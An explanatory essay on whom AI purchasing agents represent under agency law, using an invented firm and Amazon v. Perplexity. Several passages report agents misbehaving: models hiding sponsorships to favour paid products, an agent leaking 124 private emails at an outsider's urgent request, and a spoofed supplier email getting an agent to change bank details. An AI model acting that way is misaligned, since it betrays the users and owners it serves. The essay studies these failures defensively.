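# Who an AI Agent Speaks For and Is Bound By When Several Parties Are Involved

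## The parties around an AI agent and what it means to be bound

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, such as by sending messages, booking travel or placing orders. Most consist of a large language model with access to software tools. A person gives the system a goal, and the system picks the steps. Questions about whom an agent represents arise mainly when it writes to outsiders, rather than when it only tidies its user's own files. For example, a supplier who receives the message "we accept your price" needs to know who has agreed to the price and who will pay it.

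In the much older legal sense, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and whose acts can change the principal's legal position. An employee who signs a supply contract for her company is its agent. AI researchers have borrowed "principal" too, and often use it more loosely, for anyone whose instructions a system should weigh. The company that trained a model may be a principal in this sense but have no part in the contracts that the model's users make. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper under review for a machine-learning conference in 2026, capitalises the legal terms to distinguish the two uses.

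### Marlow and Corvo

Marlow is an invented engineering firm in England. It has put an AI agent in its team chat, where Ana, the finance director, and Ben, an engineer, give it instructions. The agent buys parts from a supplier called Corvo. Ana has set a limit of £5,000 an order, and anything larger needs her approval. Ben decides which parts a job needs.

A separate developer trained the model that runs the agent, and trained it to follow some rules that Marlow cannot switch off, such as refusing to forge safety certificates. Marlow is the operator, the business that deploys the model for its own purposes. Ana and Ben are the agent's users. Corvo is the counterparty, an outside firm that deals with the agent and may rely on what it writes. Real arrangements often involve more parties. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of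 England and Wales, lists the model's developer, whoever prepares the training data, the software firm that builds a product on the model, the company that sells the product, and the end user.

Corvo also has an AI agent, which quotes prices and agrees delivery dates, so the two firms' agents may exchange a dozen messages before any person reads one. The Law Commission describes a similar arrangement, in which a traveller's agent negotiates the price of a room with a hotel's agent. It also describes a worse case, in which the agents of two competitors collude on price without either company finding out. Corvo's agent acts for Corvo. Its messages may be phrased as orders ("send payment today"), but Corvo has no right to direct Marlow's agent, just as a human salesman has no right to direct Marlow's buyer.

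The agent also affects people who have no say in what it does. Technicians will work under the lifting brackets that Ben orders. Colleagues post in the team chat, and some of what they write may end up in a message to Corvo. A rival supplier may lose business because the agent never asked it for a quote. The agent takes no instructions from any of them and does not speak for them, though a technician injured by a bad bracket may well have a claim against somebody.

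### Following, representing, performing

"The agent works for Marlow" combines three separate claims: that the agent follows Marlow's instructions, that its words represent Marlow, and that Marlow must perform what the agent agrees to. An agent represents a party when it puts forward a position that a reader should take as that party's. A party performs by delivering the goods or paying the invoice, or by paying compensation if that does not happen.

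Suppose Ben asks Marlow's agent to get forty seals for a pump repair. Corvo's agent quotes £3,200 on thirty days' credit, and Marlow's agent replies, "Our finance director, Ana, accepts the price and the credit terms." The agent is following Ben's request, but its message presents the acceptance as Ana's decision. Marlow owes the money, because a director who openly accepts terms for her company does not ordinarily take on the debt herself.

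The separation matters because each part can fail on its own, and a firm needs to know which one failed before it can fix the problem. If Ana never saw the quote, the message misreports her, but the order is still within the limit and Marlow very probably owes the money. If Ben left the firm last week and the agent still took his order, it followed the wrong person's instructions, though what it told Corvo about price and quantity may all be accurate.

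The developer's rules shape everything the agent does, so in one respect the agent follows the developer as well as Ben. That does not make the developer a party to the purchase of forty seals. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that they fall outside agency law's existing categories.

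### Two senses of "bound"

Instructions bind the agent, and the agent's undertakings bind Marlow. The verb is the same and the relations have little in common.

A human agent has a legal duty to follow the principal's lawful instructions. The standard American statement of the law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within the authority that the principal has actually given, and to comply with lawful instructions from the principal "and persons designated by the principal". On the simplest reading of the example, Marlow the company is the only principal in law, and Ana and Ben are persons it has designated to give instructions.

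A human buyer who ignored the £5,000 limit would breach that duty, and Marlow could dismiss or sue him. Marlow's AI agent owes no such duty. Its training, the text of its configuration and perhaps a software check that rejects orders over £5,000 hold it to the limit, and these controls can be judged only by whether they work.

The other sense concerns a person's obligation to an outsider. If the agent's order binds Marlow, Corvo can demand payment and go to court for it. Even if the agent broke its instructions by ordering a £7,000 compressor, Marlow may owe the £7,000, depending on what Marlow has led Corvo to believe. An agent can also follow its instructions and make a promise that does not bind the person it names. If Ben tells the agent to assure Corvo that Marlow's largest client will guarantee the bill, and the agent does so, the client owes nothing, because it never let Marlow or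 anyone else make that promise for it.

A firm can therefore learn little from tests of whether an agent follows instructions about what the firm will end up owing. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science has robust ways of thinking about how to make an agent do what its principal wants and no more, but it has neglected loyalty and the third parties who deal with the agent, both of which are central to agency law.

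### Agency law in outline

Agency law determines when one person's acts create obligations for another. The Restatement has no force in England, where Marlow trades, but it is still a fair guide to the basics. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was its Reporter (in effect its chief drafter), writes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that basic agency doctrines are similar across common-law countries, arguably more so than doctrines in other areas of law.

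Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which means that the agent owes the principal loyalty. The relationship arises when the principal shows the agent that he assents to the agent's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so. Every element is required, so paying for someone's work without a right to control it does not make that person the payer's agent. DeMott cites an American case in which a sponsor gave a website $8,000 but had no right to decide what it published, and the judges agreed that the site's operator was not the sponsor's agent.

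The definition mentions two people, but agency would have little point without a third. The Restatement's introduction, quoted by Desai (2026) in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, lists the usual parties as the agent, the principal and the outsiders with whom the agent interacts. The textbook writer Kleinberger (2011) calls the agent the principal's "interface" with others. Whether an order binds the principal to an outsider depends largely on authority, which can arise in several ways.

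*Actual authority* is the power that a principal has given an agent. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has it if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wishes the act. Actual authority is express when the principal states it, as Ana does by configuring the agent to order parts from Corvo for up to £5,000. It is implied when it follows from the nature of the task or from past practice. For example, nobody told the agent it could book delivery slots, but an order for parts is useless without one, and Marlow has let the agent book them for months. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests in a 2026 overview of AI agents and liability that settings and permission toggles could serve as evidence of express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a kind of task without stepping in may create implied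 authority.

*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did (section 2.03). Ana e-mails Corvo, "Our AI agent handles all our orders now," and does not mention the limit. When a £7,000 order arrives, Corvo has good reason to take it as Marlow's. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that both kinds of authority need a reasonable belief that comes from the principal's conduct, but actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's.

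An agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, tells jurors that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If Marlow's agent writes to a firm that has never heard of it, "I have authority to spend £50,000," that claim does not increase its power to bind Marlow. The rule matters especially for language models, which can produce a confident claim of authority as easily as any other sentence. The principal's conduct must also suggest authority for the particular transaction. DeMott describes a court that refused to treat a company e-mail address, on its own, as a sign that its holder was authorised to buy railway cars for the company.

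*Ratification* is the principal's later acceptance of an act that was unauthorised when done. The American Law Institute says it treats the act "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Suppose Marlow has told Corvo nothing about its agent, and the agent orders £6,400 of bearings. Ana reads the invoice, sees that the order exceeded the limit, and writes to Corvo that Marlow will take them. Marlow now owes £6,400. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal's assent is one-sided, so it does not need a new bargain with the agent.

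Ratification requires knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. Frankfurt Kurnit's somewhat looser version requires the principal to knowingly accept the benefits of the act. Ana's letter is enough under either wording. It is much less clear that Marlow ratifies anything if its accounts software pays the invoice overnight and nobody at the firm has noticed the order.

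### Where the doctrine fits badly

These rules developed around human agents, as the Restatement's wording shows. Section 3.05 allows "any person" to serve as an agent, and a computer program is not a person in law. Kleinberger's textbook states flatly that a machine or program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. DeMott agrees, and compares the so-called electronic agent to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, an instrument of whoever uses it.

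AI systems also cannot give the consent that Section 1.01 requires of an agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that they cannot form agreements or hold property, and that programming a system to behave dutifully does not give it a duty. Suing an AI agent is of little use because, in Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, it cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. This removes much of what keeps human agents honest, because a person who oversteps risks losing money, a job and a reputation. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying the problems (hidden information, wide discretion, loyalty) but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

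Another difficulty is that several people may give the agent orders. Section 3.16 of the Restatement expressly lets several coprincipals appoint one agent for the same matter, so *AI Agents are not ready* slightly overstates the problem when it objects that agency law presumes one principal and one agent. The objection is stronger when applied to the developer, whose rules override Ana's and Ben's and whom neither of them appointed.

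Of these parts of agency law, apparent authority fits AI agents best. It depends on what Marlow did and what Corvo reasonably believed, and both are firms run by people. Section 2.03 also refers to "an agent or other actor". Actual authority fits less well, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court would have to substitute something for that belief, perhaps how a sensible person would read Ana's configuration. The agent's own duties of loyalty and obedience fit worst, because they require somebody to owe them.

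Whether a court treats the AI system as something like an agent or as a tool can also make a practical difference. If the system is like an agent, the £5,000 limit caps its authority, and Corvo must find something in Marlow's own conduct to hold Marlow to the £7,000 order. If it is a tool, the order looks more like Marlow's own message, sent by a faulty machine, and the limit was an internal setting that Corvo never saw. DeMott's comparison gives some support to the tool view, because she denies that a malfunctioning program is like an employee on a "frolic" of his own, for whose wrongs the employer is not liable. Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised the conduct, which uses the language of agency without making the software an agent in law.

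On either view, the duties fall on people and companies. The Law Commission writes that AI systems currently have no separate legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and an injured party must find a person or company to answer for what they do. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached the same conclusion in July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the group holds that an AI system cannot owe duties and that nobody can be vicariously liable for its acts as such, in the way an employer is liable for an employee's. A company may still be liable for an AI system's false statement if the company adopted or authorised the statement, or presented it as its own.

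Legislatures could change this, since legal systems decide what has legal personality. The Law Commission notes that a river in New Zealand and temples in India have it. The Commission sets out reasons for extending some form of it to AI, such as that it might fill gaps where no one is liable, and reasons against, such as that developers might use the AI as a shield against liability. It makes no proposal. For now, if the bearings arrive and Corvo isn't paid, its claim is against Marlow.

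### Models, instances, sessions and memory

A human buyer who agrees to a price on Monday is the same person on Thursday, but describing what persists of an AI agent over that time requires several terms. The *model* is the trained system, essentially a very large set of numbers that the developer produces and many customers use. An *instance* is one running copy of the model. A *session* is one continuous run, in which the instance works from the text supplied to it: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results from its tools. When the session ends, that text is lost unless a person or software has stored it. *Stored memory* is whatever the system keeps outside the model, such as notes or an order log, and loads into a later session.

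At Marlow, Ana and Ben may each have an instance running at the same time, and neither instance has access to the other's conversation unless the software shares it. If Corvo agreed on Monday to hold a price until Friday and no record of this exists, a session opened on Thursday starts without that information. The developer may replace the model over a weekend while the agent's name in the chat stays the same. Corvo's agent might run on the same model as Marlow's, but the two firms would still be separate parties. Which running systems count as one agent is a hard question, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats it as an urgent practical one. Marlow's obligations to Corvo do not depend on the answer, because they are the company's obligations.

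## Deciding whom the agent acts for

Marlow's agent clearly acts for Marlow, because the company runs it, the company's own staff instruct it, and everyone involved wants cheap seals that arrive on time. In many other deployments, the business that runs the agent and the person who uses it are strangers with different interests. For example, a retailer may put an assistant on its website, or a software company may sell one that will shop anywhere. Somebody then has to choose whether the agent represents the user, the operator or both. They have to do this before setting spending limits and passwords, since any authority an agent has is authority to act for someone.

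An AI agent can help a person without representing her. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The agent does what she asks, but she is at best the third party, a customer dealing with the airline through its agent. The paper also describes an invented literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch new authors' manuscripts to hundreds of publishers. In that example, the company LitAI represents the author. Its AI agents cannot even be its subagents, because a subagent must answer personally to the author and put her interests above LitAI's.

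*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a later version of the same paper by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, summarises the Restatement's rule that an agent may serve several principals, including opposing sides, only with the informed consent of all of them. If an online marketplace offered a single agent to negotiate for both Marlow and Corvo, every pound it saved one firm would cost the other a pound. Both firms might still accept that conflict for the speed, but they would need to know about it first.

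### How developers rank the parties

The company that trained the model ranks these parties before a deployer decides anything. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, calls this ranking a chain of command. In the February 2025 edition, which *AI Agents and the Law* describes, platform instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and default guidelines last. "Platform" refers to OpenAI's own rules, and "developer" means a business that builds a product on the model, as Marlow, the operator, does. Later editions split OpenAI's level into rules that nobody can override and rules that OpenAI can vary from one setting to another.

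The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses the same order, with Anthropic first, then operators, then users. It compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose instructions an employee will follow without being given reasons, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Users have some protections that no operator can remove, so the order is not strict. An operator may limit Claude to questions about one product, but may not turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should not manipulate users against their own interests or help with clearly illegal acts against them, such as unlawful collection of their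 data.

People and agents outside the order cannot direct the model. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat an instruction in a supplier's e-mail or from another company's AI agent as information about what the sender wants. The Model Spec likewise gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic still wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards these outsiders. In a negotiation, the other side can expect Claude to be truthful, but not to seek a good price for them.

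These documents rank the user last, but I don't think the order alone shows that the agent fails to represent the user. A solicitor also puts the law and her profession's rules first, then her firm's policies, and follows the client's instructions within those limits. She still represents the client because the firm may not use its higher position to profit by acting against the client's interests. Anthropic's minimum protections for users only partly impose such a rule. For example, an operator probably satisfies them if its assistant tells no lies but shows the operator's own products first.

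### Loyalty where the instructions run out

A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but agents make most of their choices on points that no instruction covers. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, gives the example of a human agent whose principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for at most $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. An agent who picks UPS because the Postal Service has been unreliable lately would likely be acting within his implied authority, even though the principal never mentioned UPS.

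The paper compares implied authority with value alignment, the attempt in AI research to make systems do what people want even when the stated objective is incomplete. In both cases, nobody can list every acceptable act in advance. Training helps a model guess what a request leaves out, but the right guess depends on the circumstances. For example, a shopping bot once bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, which seems absurd in an ordinary week but a little less so during a bird flu shortage.

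When an agent fills a gap in its instructions, implied authority concerns how far it may go, and loyalty concerns whose interests it should serve. A human agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not bill the full sum and keep the difference, even if the principal never forbade it. The Restatement's commentary treats the duty of loyalty as a general principle that saves the principal from spelling out everything the agent can and cannot do.

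Riedl and Desai then describe two ways in which an AI agent could fall short of that duty without disobeying anyone. A user asks for a phonograph for under $500, and two sellers offer identical ones. In the first case, the agent picks the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches values the developer trained into the model. In the second, the operator has told the agent to favour certain sellers, so it might pay $450 when another seller is asking $425. In both cases, the user gets a phonograph within budget and may never learn that they overpaid.

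These agents were helpful and did no visible harm by the usual standards of AI training, so the paper recommends that developers train for loyalty as a separate aim, within the limits of the law. The animal-cruelty case seems easier to fix. Some users would gladly pay extra to avoid animal cruelty, and a sentence explaining the choice would let the others decline. In the second case, the party that wrote the preference also collects the money, so it has a reason to leave that sentence out.

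### The developer as a shadow principal

A shopper could at least ask the operator about its deals with sellers, but the influence of whoever built the agent is harder to see. These builders are the "shadow principals" mentioned earlier. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) uses "developers" broadly, for the companies that design, build and market AI agents for others to deploy. Lee describes their influence over what an agent does as "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete", even while the agent supposedly acts for its user.

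Ana cannot inspect the training that influences Marlow's orders. Her own instructions still determine most of what the agent buys, which is what "incomplete" refers to. Lee thinks agency law cannot yet deal with such companies, but wants to rework its existing tools rather than abandon them.

Cheong and colleagues divide influence over an AI agent into layers. One company trains the model, and another may host it under its own policies. An application developer adds the surrounding software and standing instructions, outside services supply tools and data, and the user types a request. None of these parties on its own fits the legal role of agent, and the user has no contract with most of them. The legal definition of agency depends on control, which here is spread over layers that the user can neither see nor change. The AI company's training also produces the reasoning that later interprets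 instructions, whereas a human agent already has a mind of their own when the principal instructs them.

This argument is strong for explaining why an agent did something. If Marlow's agent keeps choosing one brand of seal, the cause could be the training data, the supplier's catalogue or a line in the configuration that Ana forgot, and each has a different owner. The argument is weaker for deciding whom the agent represented. Human buyers are also influenced by their schooling, former employers and professional bodies, but a supplier can know whose order it has received without tracing those influences. In the same way, Corvo can know that it dealt with Marlow. Layered control mainly causes problems for the part of agency law that covers the agent's duties to its principal. An operator can reduce those problems by saying whom its agent acts for and taking responsibility for the agent's conduct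 itself, which is roughly the outcome in the LitAI example.

There is some evidence that operators can turn models against users in practice. Cheong and colleagues cite a test by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which 23 language models recommended products. Most of the models favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They even promoted payday loans when the operator told them to. The models misled users through omission and slanted framing, without telling outright lies. The test included older models, so it may overstate the problem in the newest ones. Still, it suggests that an operator should not count on the developer's rules to keep its agent loyal.

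Outsiders can also get an agent to act for them against its owner's interests. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues (2026), which the same paper describes, an AI agent handed over 124 e-mails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. In another case, the agent recognised in its reasoning that it should consult the owner first, but complied anyway. A human agent who did this would usually expect a bribe or a favour, but these agents compromised their owners' privacy with nothing to gain.

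### Can software do better than the law?

The law is a rather clumsy way to discipline human agents. A buyer who takes kickbacks may have to repay them, but only if his employer finds out and thinks a lawsuit is worth the cost. Software can sometimes make a breach impossible. If Marlow's payment system rejects orders above £5,000, there is no need to deter anyone from placing one. *AI Agents and the Law* makes a similar point about online commerce, where programs interact through fixed interfaces (APIs) that require a login and proof of payment. A purchase beyond the user's credit limit fails, and a bank can often reverse a mistaken one.

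Software can also avoid a conflict of interest that a human broker cannot, because the broker cannot forget which seller pays him while he compares prices. An operator can keep commission data away from the part of the system that ranks offers, fix the ranking rule in ordinary code, and record every offer the system found. An auditor could then check the choice from the record without relying on the model's explanation, which Cheong and colleagues warn often does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

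Deployers should take this reply seriously, but it works best for duties that someone can state exactly, such as staying under a limit or keeping one client's files away from another's agent. The legal duty of loyalty, by contrast, is useful because it covers cases that nobody foresaw. Cheong and colleagues observe that for an AI agent, a standard once used to judge conduct becomes a design specification, which somebody has to write in advance.

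The harder problem is who writes the code. An operator that takes commission also decides whether the ranking code has access to commission data. No payment interface will catch a £450 purchase that should have cost £425, because the buyer can afford both. The law may work better here than its critics suggest, since the operator, unlike the software, has money and a reputation to lose. It makes sense to enforce limits and record-keeping in code, and to place the legal duty not to profit secretly on the operator.

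### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit has had to decide who is acting when an AI agent uses a website, though only under an anti-hacking law. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to rule on how that law applies to AI agents.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can search and shop at the user's direction. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to send the identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal statute against entering computers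 without authorisation, and a similar Californian law.

Amazon's customers had let the Assistant into their password-protected accounts, and the dispute was over whether their permission was enough. On 9 March 2026 the district court decided that it probably was not and granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from the store while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon itself had not authorised the access. Another law firm, Bristows, reports that the court also found that the Assistant had obtained private account information and passed it to Perplexity's servers.

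Perplexity appealed. At the hearing, according to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested one analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. Judge John Hinderaker wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent, which the statute requires.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court read "access" as entering a computer system itself, and noted that the statute punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. It considered the Assistant, "however advanced", to be a tool.

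The product's architecture cleared Perplexity. Calling the Assistant a tool could not have decided the case alone, because a company can use a tool to break into a computer. When a customer asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on her machine then carries out the instructions, and Amazon's servers exchange messages only with that browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had explained this to the court in a brief and notes that the judges found its description the clearest.

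The court also used this fact to distinguish its earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The Californian statute defines access more broadly, but the court held that it also concerns the person who accesses the system or causes the access. Ropes & Gray add that the judges invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's theory could have made ordinary customers criminals for using an AI browser.

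The court was also unimpressed by the harm Amazon claimed, part of which was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product for the customer. Cooley reports that the judges found this evidence weak and abstract. Amazon, the seller, was in effect questioning the Assistant's loyalty to its user. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

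The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They also left open the possibility of a different result where an AI company has more control over its agent or the company's servers contact the website directly. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, they ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to succeed, based on the evidence so far.

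In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on McCarthy's post where this leaves Perplexity's customers, since Amazon might pursue them if they are the ones who access Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the statute, called the ruling "a win for user control". Goldman is more torn, because he dislikes the idea of people having to check every website's terms before visiting it but also asks why the law should not back a site owner's clearly stated wishes.

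On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026), and on 10 September the court again refused to restore the ban. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The notice treated the breach as a matter of the customer's contract, much as the footnote had suggested. Amazon objected, among other things, that Muse did not identify itself.

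In November the trial judge heard Perplexity's request to dismiss the amended case and indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity employees "doing the tinkering", might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge then cut some claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published on 1 December). Claims tied to particular devices and to what Perplexity's staff did are what one would expect if the case still depends on who or what contacts Amazon.

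The ruling is of limited use to a deployer because the court decided only who accessed a computer under two American statutes. It did not hold that the Assistant represents its user, that Perplexity owes the user loyalty, or that the user must pay for whatever the Assistant buys. The ruling also offers little support to an operator whose agent runs in a data centre and contacts websites directly. Marlow trades in England, so a different statute would apply. The question would also be simpler, because Marlow is both the operator and the users' employer, and access by either would be traced to the same company.

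### A shopping assistant on commission

Suppose Marlow lets Ben use an outside company's shopping assistant for small purchases. Ben asks it for a pressure gauge for under £500. Corvo sells one for £450, and another supplier offers the identical gauge, with the same delivery date, for £425. Corvo pays the assistant's operator 4 per cent commission and the other supplier pays nothing. If Ben buys Corvo's gauge on the assistant's recommendation, the operator earns £18 and Marlow pays £25 more than it needed to.

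If the operator advertises the assistant as the buyer's representative, it should recommend the £425 gauge. A human agent in its position could not take a secret commission and would have to tell Marlow anything material that Marlow would want to know. Ben would not learn that the same gauge is £25 cheaper elsewhere from a line in the terms saying "we may earn commission from partners". It is uncertain whether a court would hold the operator to a human agent's duties, partly because contracts can narrow them, but the operator should understand what "acts for you" means to a buyer without a court ruling.

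The operator could instead run the assistant openly as a sales channel for Corvo and have it discuss only Corvo's gauges. *AI Agents and the Law* quotes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which a seller's assistant, asked about a competitor's product, offers to describe the seller's similar ones. That is acceptable from a salesman, and Ben knows to check prices elsewhere. It would still be wrong for the assistant to claim that no cheaper gauge exists.

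For the agent to serve both sides, Ben and Corvo would both have to know of the arrangement and agree to it, and the commission would have to stop favouring the recommendation of one seller over another. Charging every supplier the same 4 per cent nearly achieves this, but the operator would still earn £18 on the dearer gauge and £17 on the cheaper one. A flat fee per order would remove that £1 difference. It would still leave out suppliers who refuse to pay any fee, and Ben should know that too.

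The operator or a wary customer can easily test a declared policy by repeating the request with the two suppliers' names swapped and everything else unchanged. If the assistant still recommends Corvo when Corvo has the higher price, it is working for Corvo, regardless of the policy on the website.

### Questions to answer in writing

A deployer should settle these points before the agent contacts anyone, and keep the answers where staff can find them. Marlow's answers are short because its case is simple.

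1. **Which person or company does the agent represent when it writes to an outsider?** Marlow, the company. It does not represent Ana or Ben personally, and it does not represent the developer.
2. **Who may instruct it, and on what subjects?** Ana on money and Ben on parts. Marlow also needs a rule for when the two disagree.
3. **Does anyone else gain from its choices, in money or in data?** Marlow takes no commission, but Ana should ask whether the software vendor does, and whether the vendor uses Marlow's orders for anything else.
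4. **If it represents more than one party, has each of them agreed, knowing about the others?** Marlow's agent represents only Marlow. A marketplace's agent might have to stop here.
5. **When the instructions run out, whose interest decides, and when must the agent stop and ask?** Marlow's interest decides. The agent asks Ben before it substitutes a part, even a cheaper one.
6. **Which of the developer's rules can the deployer not change, and how will the agent report that one of them has stopped a task?** The agent will not forge a safety certificate, and it must tell Ben that it has refused, so that he does not assume the paperwork is on its way.
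7. **What does the agent owe the outsiders it deals with?** Corvo gets true statements about who is buying and what Marlow has decided. It gets no help in raising its price.
8. **Whose computer and whose account does the agent use to enter other companies' systems, and do those companies' terms allow it?** It uses Marlow's own account on Corvo's ordering site, and Ben has asked Corvo whether an AI agent may log in.
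9. **Which of these answers does software enforce, and who checks the rest?** The payment system enforces the limit. Ana reads a sample of the agent's orders each month alongside the offers it turned down.

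## Setting what the agent may do

When Ana set up Marlow's agent, she typed "buy what we need from Corvo". A new human buyer would understand that this did not cover a £40,000 lathe, and would know who to ask. The software that checks orders lacks that background knowledge, so Ana has to turn her sentence into a grant, a record of what the agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when.

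| Field | Marlow's entry |
|---|---|
| Given by | Marlow, through Ana |
| Held by | Marlow's purchasing agent, under its own login |
| Who may call on it | Ben, for parts; Ana |
| Supplier | Corvo only |
| Permitted acts | Ask for quotes, order parts, book delivery slots |
| Limit | £5,000 an order, including VAT and delivery; orders for the same job within seven days count as one |
| Above the limit | Prepare the order and wait for Ana |
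| Excluded | Changing bank details, giving guarantees, signing long-term supply contracts |
| Sub-delegation | Up to £1,000 an order, to agents that Marlow runs, which may not delegate further |
| Expires | 31 March 2027 |

Most of these entries cover cases that "£5,000 an order" does not settle. Bearings priced at £4,400 cost £5,280 once Corvo adds 20 per cent VAT, so Ana has to decide which figure counts. Without the seven-day rule, the agent could buy a £7,000 compressor by ordering the body and the motor separately, perhaps without intending to avoid the limit. A spending limit would also not rule out the excluded acts, because a guarantee, for example, costs nothing on the day it is given. The expiry date gives Ana an occasion to review the grant, which ends on that date even if an earlier withdrawal was lost when a session ended.

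Security engineers call the general aim least privilege: giving each user or program only the access that its task needs. It is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a payroll program, which does the same thing every month. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Marlow's record partly answers this by fixing the supplier, the money and the kinds of act. It leaves the choice of parts open because Ana cannot predict which seal will fail next.

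### Able to act and authorised to act

Ana's record sets what the agent is authorised to do, but its logins and tools determine what it is able to do, and many firms hand these over in a hurry. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose team, on a tight deadline, reuses an existing account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed contracts without competition and renewed others at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", which the finance system approved automatically. The account allowed all of these actions, so the agent did not have to break into anything.

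Suppose Marlow had done the same and logged its agent in through the administrator account that three finance staff already share. An e-mail arrives, apparently from Corvo, with new bank details and a request to update Marlow's records. The agent makes the change. Neither the sender nor Ben could have edited those records, but the finance system allows the edit because it checks only the administrator account's permissions. The next payment meant for Corvo goes to a thief, and the log lists the change under "admin", which doesn't show whether the agent or one of the staff made it.

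When a program uses authority from one source to carry out a request from another, computer scientists call it the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the destination for some output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing data. A language model is especially vulnerable to this problem because it takes in requests and information as the same kind of text.

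When an agent uses a shared administrator account, the finance system can't distinguish what the agent is able to do from what it is authorized to do, because the system can check only the account. To make that distinction, it must also identify who is acting and at whose request.

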